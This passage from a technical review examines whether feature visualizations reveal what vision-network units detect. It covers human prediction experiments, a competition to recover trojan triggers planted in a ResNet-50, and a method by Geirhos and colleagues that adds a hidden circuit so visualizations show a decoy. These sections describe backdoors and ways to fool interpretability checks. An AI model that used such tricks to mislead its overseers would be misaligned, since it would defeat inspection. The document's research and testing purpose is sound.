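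The ten participants were right 82 ± 4% of the time with synthetic references and 92 ± 2% with photographs (margins are two standard errors). They also answered about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. Without any references, they performed close to chance, which was 50%. A second experiment repeated the comparison with 23 people, who were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. With only one reference image, they were right 65% and 73% of the time, respectively. Experts did no better than other participants, and choosing channels known for their clear visualizations made no significant difference.

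Photographs had an advantage as references because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that people mostly want to explain how networks respond to natural images. That is reasonable, but it makes the test poor at detecting content in the references that the unit doesn't respond to. Suppose all the references for a unit that detects stripes show zebras with hooves, standing on grass. A participant who concludes that the unit responds to hooves will still pick a photograph of a zebra over one of a teapot. The hooves and grass even help by giving participants more ways to recognize the right photograph. Only an unusual pair, such as a striped sofa and a brown horse, would reveal the mistake.

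### Predicting the effect of covering part of an image

In a harder test, people predict how covering part of a photograph will affect a channel's activation. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took photographs that strongly excite a channel of Inception V1 and made two copies of each, covering part of each copy with a plain square, 90 pixels on a side. They placed the square where it lowered the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants saw nine reference images for the channel and chose the copy that would excite it more.

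The study recruited 323 people online, and the main experiment assigned a separate group of 50 to each of five conditions. Participants were right 68 ± 4% of the time with synthetic references. Accuracy was 66% to 67% with photographs, with a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the most important patch. Without references, it was 60 ± 3%. Always choosing the copy in which the square hides less of the main object would have scored 63%.

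If synthetic images separate the causes of a response from what accompanies them, as Olah and colleagues had argued, they should work best on this task. They helped a little, but no more than photographs did. The task's design may partly explain this, since a square of fixed size often hides several features at once. Accuracy also tended to rise with the difference in activation between the two copies, so the activations in some pairs were probably too close for anyone to judge. Two of the researchers took the test and scored only 1 to 6 percentage points higher than the online participants.

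Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment with 174 people and the class outputs of three networks. People who saw images made with Olah and colleagues' method did not predict significantly better than people who saw no images, whereas people who saw MACO's images did. A better image prior can therefore improve people's predictions, even if it contains only the average strength of each spatial frequency in photographs.

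None of these experiments tested images from a generator. The synthetic images came from searches with hand-written regularization or, in MACO's case, a fixed spectrum. Borowski and colleagues say their results might not hold for other methods. Fel and colleagues left learned priors out of their automatic comparisons because such priors would inevitably win on realism. They also think the generator's contribution can't be separated from the network's. Few studies, if any, seem to have used generator-based images in the same prediction or covering tasks. The EnergyDPS raters, for example, weren't asked to predict a response.

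This is a serious gap, because the main argument for learned priors is that they make images easier for people to interpret. Realism would probably help people predict which photographs excite a unit, since photographs worked so well as references for that task. It might not help them predict the effect of covering part of an image, because photographs had no advantage there. Filling the gap would be fairly easy, since Zimmermann and colleagues gave each kind of reference its own group of participants so that other researchers could add new kinds without retesting the old ones.

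### Planting a feature and trying to find it

Another approach is to plant a known feature in the network and test whether the generated images reveal it. Nguyen and colleagues did something similar in 2016 with altered photographs, but they judged the results by eye. *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) measured how often other people could find the planted feature.

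Casper and colleagues planted 12 *trojans* in a ResNet-50. A trojan is a hidden rule that makes a network give a particular wrong answer when a trigger is present. Some triggers were small patches pasted into a photograph, such as a smiley face that changed the prediction to "bullfrog". Others changed the style of the whole photograph, for example to look like wood grain. The rest were ordinary objects that were already in some of the photographs, such as forks. Casper and colleagues relabelled the photographs containing forks as "cicada", so the network learned to give that answer when it saw a fork.

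They then used nine methods to make images that might reveal each trigger. For each method, 100 people looked at the images and tried to pick the trigger from eight options, so chance accuracy was 12.5%. Two of the methods adjusted a trained generator, one by changing its internal activations and the other by changing its weights, to produce patches that made the network give the target answer. Both were among the best, but no method led people to the right trigger more than half the time, and none worked for the style triggers.

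A competition the next year used the same network. Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that a retrained BigGAN set a new record for helping people find the triggers. The team that used it also identified all four extra, secret triggers. Another team did too, without generating images, by measuring the network's sensitivity to concepts named in words.

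The most realistic images came from a different entry, FEUD. It first searches for a rough image of the trigger and uses CLIP to describe it in words, then refines the image with a diffusion model. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes this as an attempt to make recovered triggers easier to interpret. FEUD's team identified three of the four secret triggers but guessed "basket" for the fourth, which was a carrot. The refinement step works from the rough image and its description, apparently without using the trojaned network again, so even convincing details added at this stage would come from the diffusion model.

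These results come closest to a human test of generator-based images, and they are encouraging. But like the prediction task, they mostly measure whether an image shows the right feature, with little penalty for showing others. Most people shown a fork beside a plate of pasta would answer "fork". We also can't tell exactly what the network learned from the labelling rule alone. Photographs with forks often contain food, and the fork trigger worked in only 30.8% of test photographs, so the network may have learned to use plates as well. A stricter test would plant a feature that the generator usually draws with something else, then ask people which of the two the network uses.

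### Images unrelated to a network's normal behaviour

Geirhos and colleagues show that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations display almost anything. They added a small circuit to Inception V1 that detects the kind of image that appears during activation maximization. The circuit outputs the original unit's response when the input is a photograph, but switches to the response of a decoy unit when the input looks like an optimized image. Activation maximization then produces an image that strongly activates the decoy, such as the Mona Lisa.

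The detector was 99.49% accurate on new images, so the circuit hardly changed how the network classified photographs, and the network's accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A second trick, which needs no detector, adds filters that stay inactive until the activation exceeds any value that photographs produce, and then dominate the search. This gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualization and left accuracy unchanged.

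Ordinary networks may have a milder version of the same problem. For each class, Geirhos and colleagues compared the responses that photographs and optimized images produce in the earlier layers of an unmodified Inception V1. Through roughly the first two thirds of the network, the responses to an optimized image of a crocodile were about as different from the responses to crocodile photographs as from the responses to photographs of other classes. The similarity increased only in the last third, so the optimized image reaches the same output largely through different units.

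A learned prior would probably help against both tricks, although the main experiments used only Olah and colleagues' method. Both tricks depend on optimized images differing from photographs, either in how they look or in how strongly they excite the unit. A good diffusion model with a limit on the activation would reduce both differences. A determined adversary could still train a new detector on the diffusion model's images. The DeePSim generator would offer less protection, since its images are easy to tell from photographs.

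Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit that applies whatever prior is used. Suppose a viewer is given the images that excite a unit most and least, along with both activations. If the viewer guesses that every other image has an activation halfway between the two, the error is at most half the range. No method of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error for neural networks in general, because for any unit there is another with the same two images that responds differently enough to other images to make the method fail.

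Two linear units are enough to see why. Let stripes and hooves each range from 0 to 1, and take

a₁ = 0.9 · stripes + 0.1 · hooves

a₂ = 0.1 · stripes + 0.9 · hooves

Both units reach their maximum of 1 when stripes and hooves are both at 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are absent. The two images and their activations are therefore identical. But for an image with stripes and no hooves, the first unit's activation is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

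A prior changes which images the search considers, but it doesn't rule out either unit. Images at intermediate activations would help more, because they would show stripes varying more than hooves for the first unit and the reverse for the second. The theorem also concerns the worst case, and real units must be more predictable than that, because people did much better than chance in Borowski and colleagues' experiments. The theorem still rules out a guarantee, so a conclusion about a particular unit needs its own test.

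### What the generator draws without the unit

A generator produces plausible pictures even when no unit is involved, so it makes sense to score those pictures too. *BrainBits* (Mayo, Wang and colleagues, 2024) did this for a related problem, reconstructing the photograph a person is looking at from an fMRI recording. The methods it studied predict a generative model's codes from brain activity, and the model turns the codes into a picture. These pictures have become very realistic, but a better generative model could make them more realistic without using any more information from the brain.

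Mayo and colleagues propose three measurements. They estimate a floor by replacing the brain data with random numbers, refitting the method and scoring the pictures. They estimate a ceiling by giving the generative model the correct codes, computed from the photograph. They also compress the brain data to a small set of numbers and record how the score changes with the size of the set. The table gives their results for BrainDiffuser, which starts from about 14,000 voxels. The rows are four measures of similarity between the picture and the photograph.

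| Measure | Without brain data | With the correct codes | Share of full performance from 50 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | 0.15 | 0.75 | 75% |
| CLIP similarity | 0.48 | 0.88 | 95% |
| SSIM | 0.15 | 0.30 | 100% |
| Pixel correlation | 0.05 | 0.70 | 89% |

BrainDiffuser gets a CLIP similarity of 0.48 from random numbers, so that score does not show partial success. Mayo and colleagues conclude that many details in the pictures come from the generative model. The random-input score is better evidence for this than the last column, because nearby voxels have similar signals and 50 well-chosen numbers may therefore preserve much of the useful information in 14,000.

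The equivalent baseline for activation maximization is a set of images that the same generator makes without using the unit's activation. For a diffusion model, these can be unguided samples. For an evolutionary search, a run with random scores in place of the unit's activation is better because it also includes the effects of the optimizer. If people find the subjects of these baseline images as clear as those of the images optimized for the unit, clarity is not evidence about what the unit detects.

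When testing for a particular feature, such as hooves in images made for a stripe unit, the baseline should be unguided images with equally strong stripes. Unguided images in general rarely contain zebras, so hooves will be more common in the stripe unit's images even though the unit doesn't respond to them. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8, unguided images with a stripe value of 2 average 1.6 for hooves, the same as the stripe unit's images, so the generator accounts for all of the hooves.

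Now take a unit with weights (1, 0.5), which does respond to hooves. With β = 2, the tilted mean is

2 · (1 + 0.8 · 0.5, 0.8 + 0.5) = (2.8, 2.6)

Unguided images with a stripe value of 2.8 average 0.8 · 2.8 = 2.24 for hooves. The excess of 0.36 comes from the unit. This comparison can detect that the unit responds to hooves even when the generator also tends to produce them. However, it requires many images rather than a single optimized one, a method that samples the tilted distribution accurately, and a correct guess about which feature to match.

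### Images made without a generator

Images made without a generator offer another check, because any structure in them cannot come from a generator. Until recently, these images were often too hard to read to be much use, especially for newer networks, but two methods from 2025 produce much clearer ones.

VITAL, a method from Görgün and colleagues, makes an image whose internal features resemble those of real photographs. It runs the photographs and the image through the network and sorts each channel's activations from lowest to highest. It then changes the image's pixels to reduce the differences between the sorted lists. This discourages repetitive patterns, because a channel that responds to eyes will be active in far more places in an image full of eyes than in the photographs. For hidden units, VITAL also weights each feature by an estimate of how much it contributes to the unit's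 response.

CLIP correctly classified 66.6% of the images VITAL generated for a ResNet-50, compared with 69.1% of real photographs and 12.9% of MACO's images. For the class "zebra", Görgün and colleagues visualized the three most relevant channels in the last hidden layer, and the images showed the coat's stripes and texture. This supports the idea that stripes in a generated zebra can come from the network.

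VITAL rules out a generator as the source of a feature, but it still has a strong prior because it matches the features of real photographs, which reflect photographers' habits. For a class output, it uses random photographs of the class. For a hidden unit, it uses the patches that excite the unit most. If these show zebras on grass, matching their features can reproduce the grass. The weighting should reduce this, but only if the relevance estimates are accurate.

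*Direct Ascent Synthesis* uses neither a generator nor reference photographs. Fort and Whitaker (2025), in *Direct Ascent Synthesis*, build an image from layers of increasing resolution, from a single pixel to 224 by 224:

image = ½ + ½ · tanh(P₁ + … + P₂₂₄)

Each P is one layer, enlarged to full size before the addition, and tanh keeps the pixel values within bounds. The search adjusts all the layers together to bring the image's CLIP encoding closer to that of a written description. A pixel in a coarse layer covers a large area, so its gradient is the sum of the gradients across that area. Consistent changes reinforce each other, while pixel-level noise mostly cancels out. The search also randomly shifts the image and adds noise to it.

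With 100 steps and no generative training, this produced recognizable images of volcanic eruptions and winter scenes in Cambridge. When Fort and Whitaker optimized the pixels directly, they got the usual meaningless patterns. A coherent scene therefore doesn't prove that a generator was used, since a classifier-like network and a simple preference for broad structure can be enough to produce one.

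Fort and Whitaker haven't yet shown the same for hidden units, because they targeted CLIP's final encoding. They suggest using earlier layers in future work. They also added instructions to many of their searches, such as to avoid written text and multiple exposures, so some of the images' tidiness comes from those instructions.

A search of this kind could still be useful for the stripe unit. If it repeatedly produced hooves, a generator's biases could not explain them, and neither could the layers, which contain no information about animals. Producing only stripes would be weaker evidence that the unit does not respond to hooves, since generator-free searches often return fragments even when the unit prefers a whole object.

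### Taking a zebra apart

The most direct way to find out what a unit's activation depends on is to edit the image and measure the activation again. Suppose a researcher suspects that a unit detects stripes, and a guided diffusion model has generated a zebra on grass for it. Three edits can test this suspicion.

1. **Remove the stripes.** Repaint the coat in one colour and keep the outline, the shading and the background. If the activation falls, something about the pattern matters. It could be contrast instead of stripes, so the researcher should also try spots with the same contrast. If the activation stays high, this image doesn't need its stripes.
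2. **Remove the body.** Keep a patch of the striped coat on a plain background. If the activation stays high, the head, the hooves and the grass are unnecessary. If it falls, the unit may need the animal, or the patch may be too small or in the wrong place.
3. **Put the stripes on a sofa.** If the activation stays high, stripes are enough even on an object that is nothing like a zebra. If it falls, the unit may need an animal as well, or the sofa's stripes may be too wide or too straight. Fabric with a zebra print would help to tell these apart.

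The last image in the comparison is a plain sofa, since the unit might respond to any sofa. The table shows the expected activations of four idealized units, where 10 is a strong response and 1 is a weak one.

| The unit responds to | Zebra | Zebra with a plain coat | Striped sofa | Plain sofa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stripes | 10 | 1 | 10 | 1 |
| An animal's body | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| Stripes and a body together | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
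| Either stripes or a body | 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The last row shows why one edit isn't enough. If a unit responds to either the stripes or the body, removing only one of them doesn't change its response, so each edit alone suggests that the removed feature is irrelevant. Only the plain sofa, which has neither, shows that the unit responds only when at least one is present.

Real results will usually fall between these patterns. If the four activations were 10, 3, 8 and 1, stripes would add 7 on both the animal and the sofa, and the body would add 2 with or without stripes. The researcher could describe the unit as mainly a stripe detector, with a smaller preference for something about the body. Painting out only the hooves would show whether they contribute to the increase of 2.

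The edits can introduce unintended changes. A grey square adds edges to the image. A diffusion model asked to repaint the coat may turn the zebra into a horse and change its mane and surroundings. Editing by hand, making an equally large change elsewhere in the image, and using more than one editing tool all help separate the effect of the missing feature from the effect of the edit.

Casper, Li and colleagues warn that a generated image with a recognizable subject may influence a network through hidden patterns rather than through that subject. If the zebra image contains such a pattern, repainting the coat would destroy it along with the stripes, and the fall in activation would look like evidence that the unit detects stripes. Photographs of zebras, horses and striped sofas avoid this problem because nobody optimized them for the unit.

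The same procedure works for a living neuron, but spike counts are so noisy that a single comparison could easily miss the effect of the hooves. Averaging 20 presentations of each image reduces the random variation by a factor of about 4.5. Testing the edits on an encoding model avoids the noise, but the result then depends on the model's errors.
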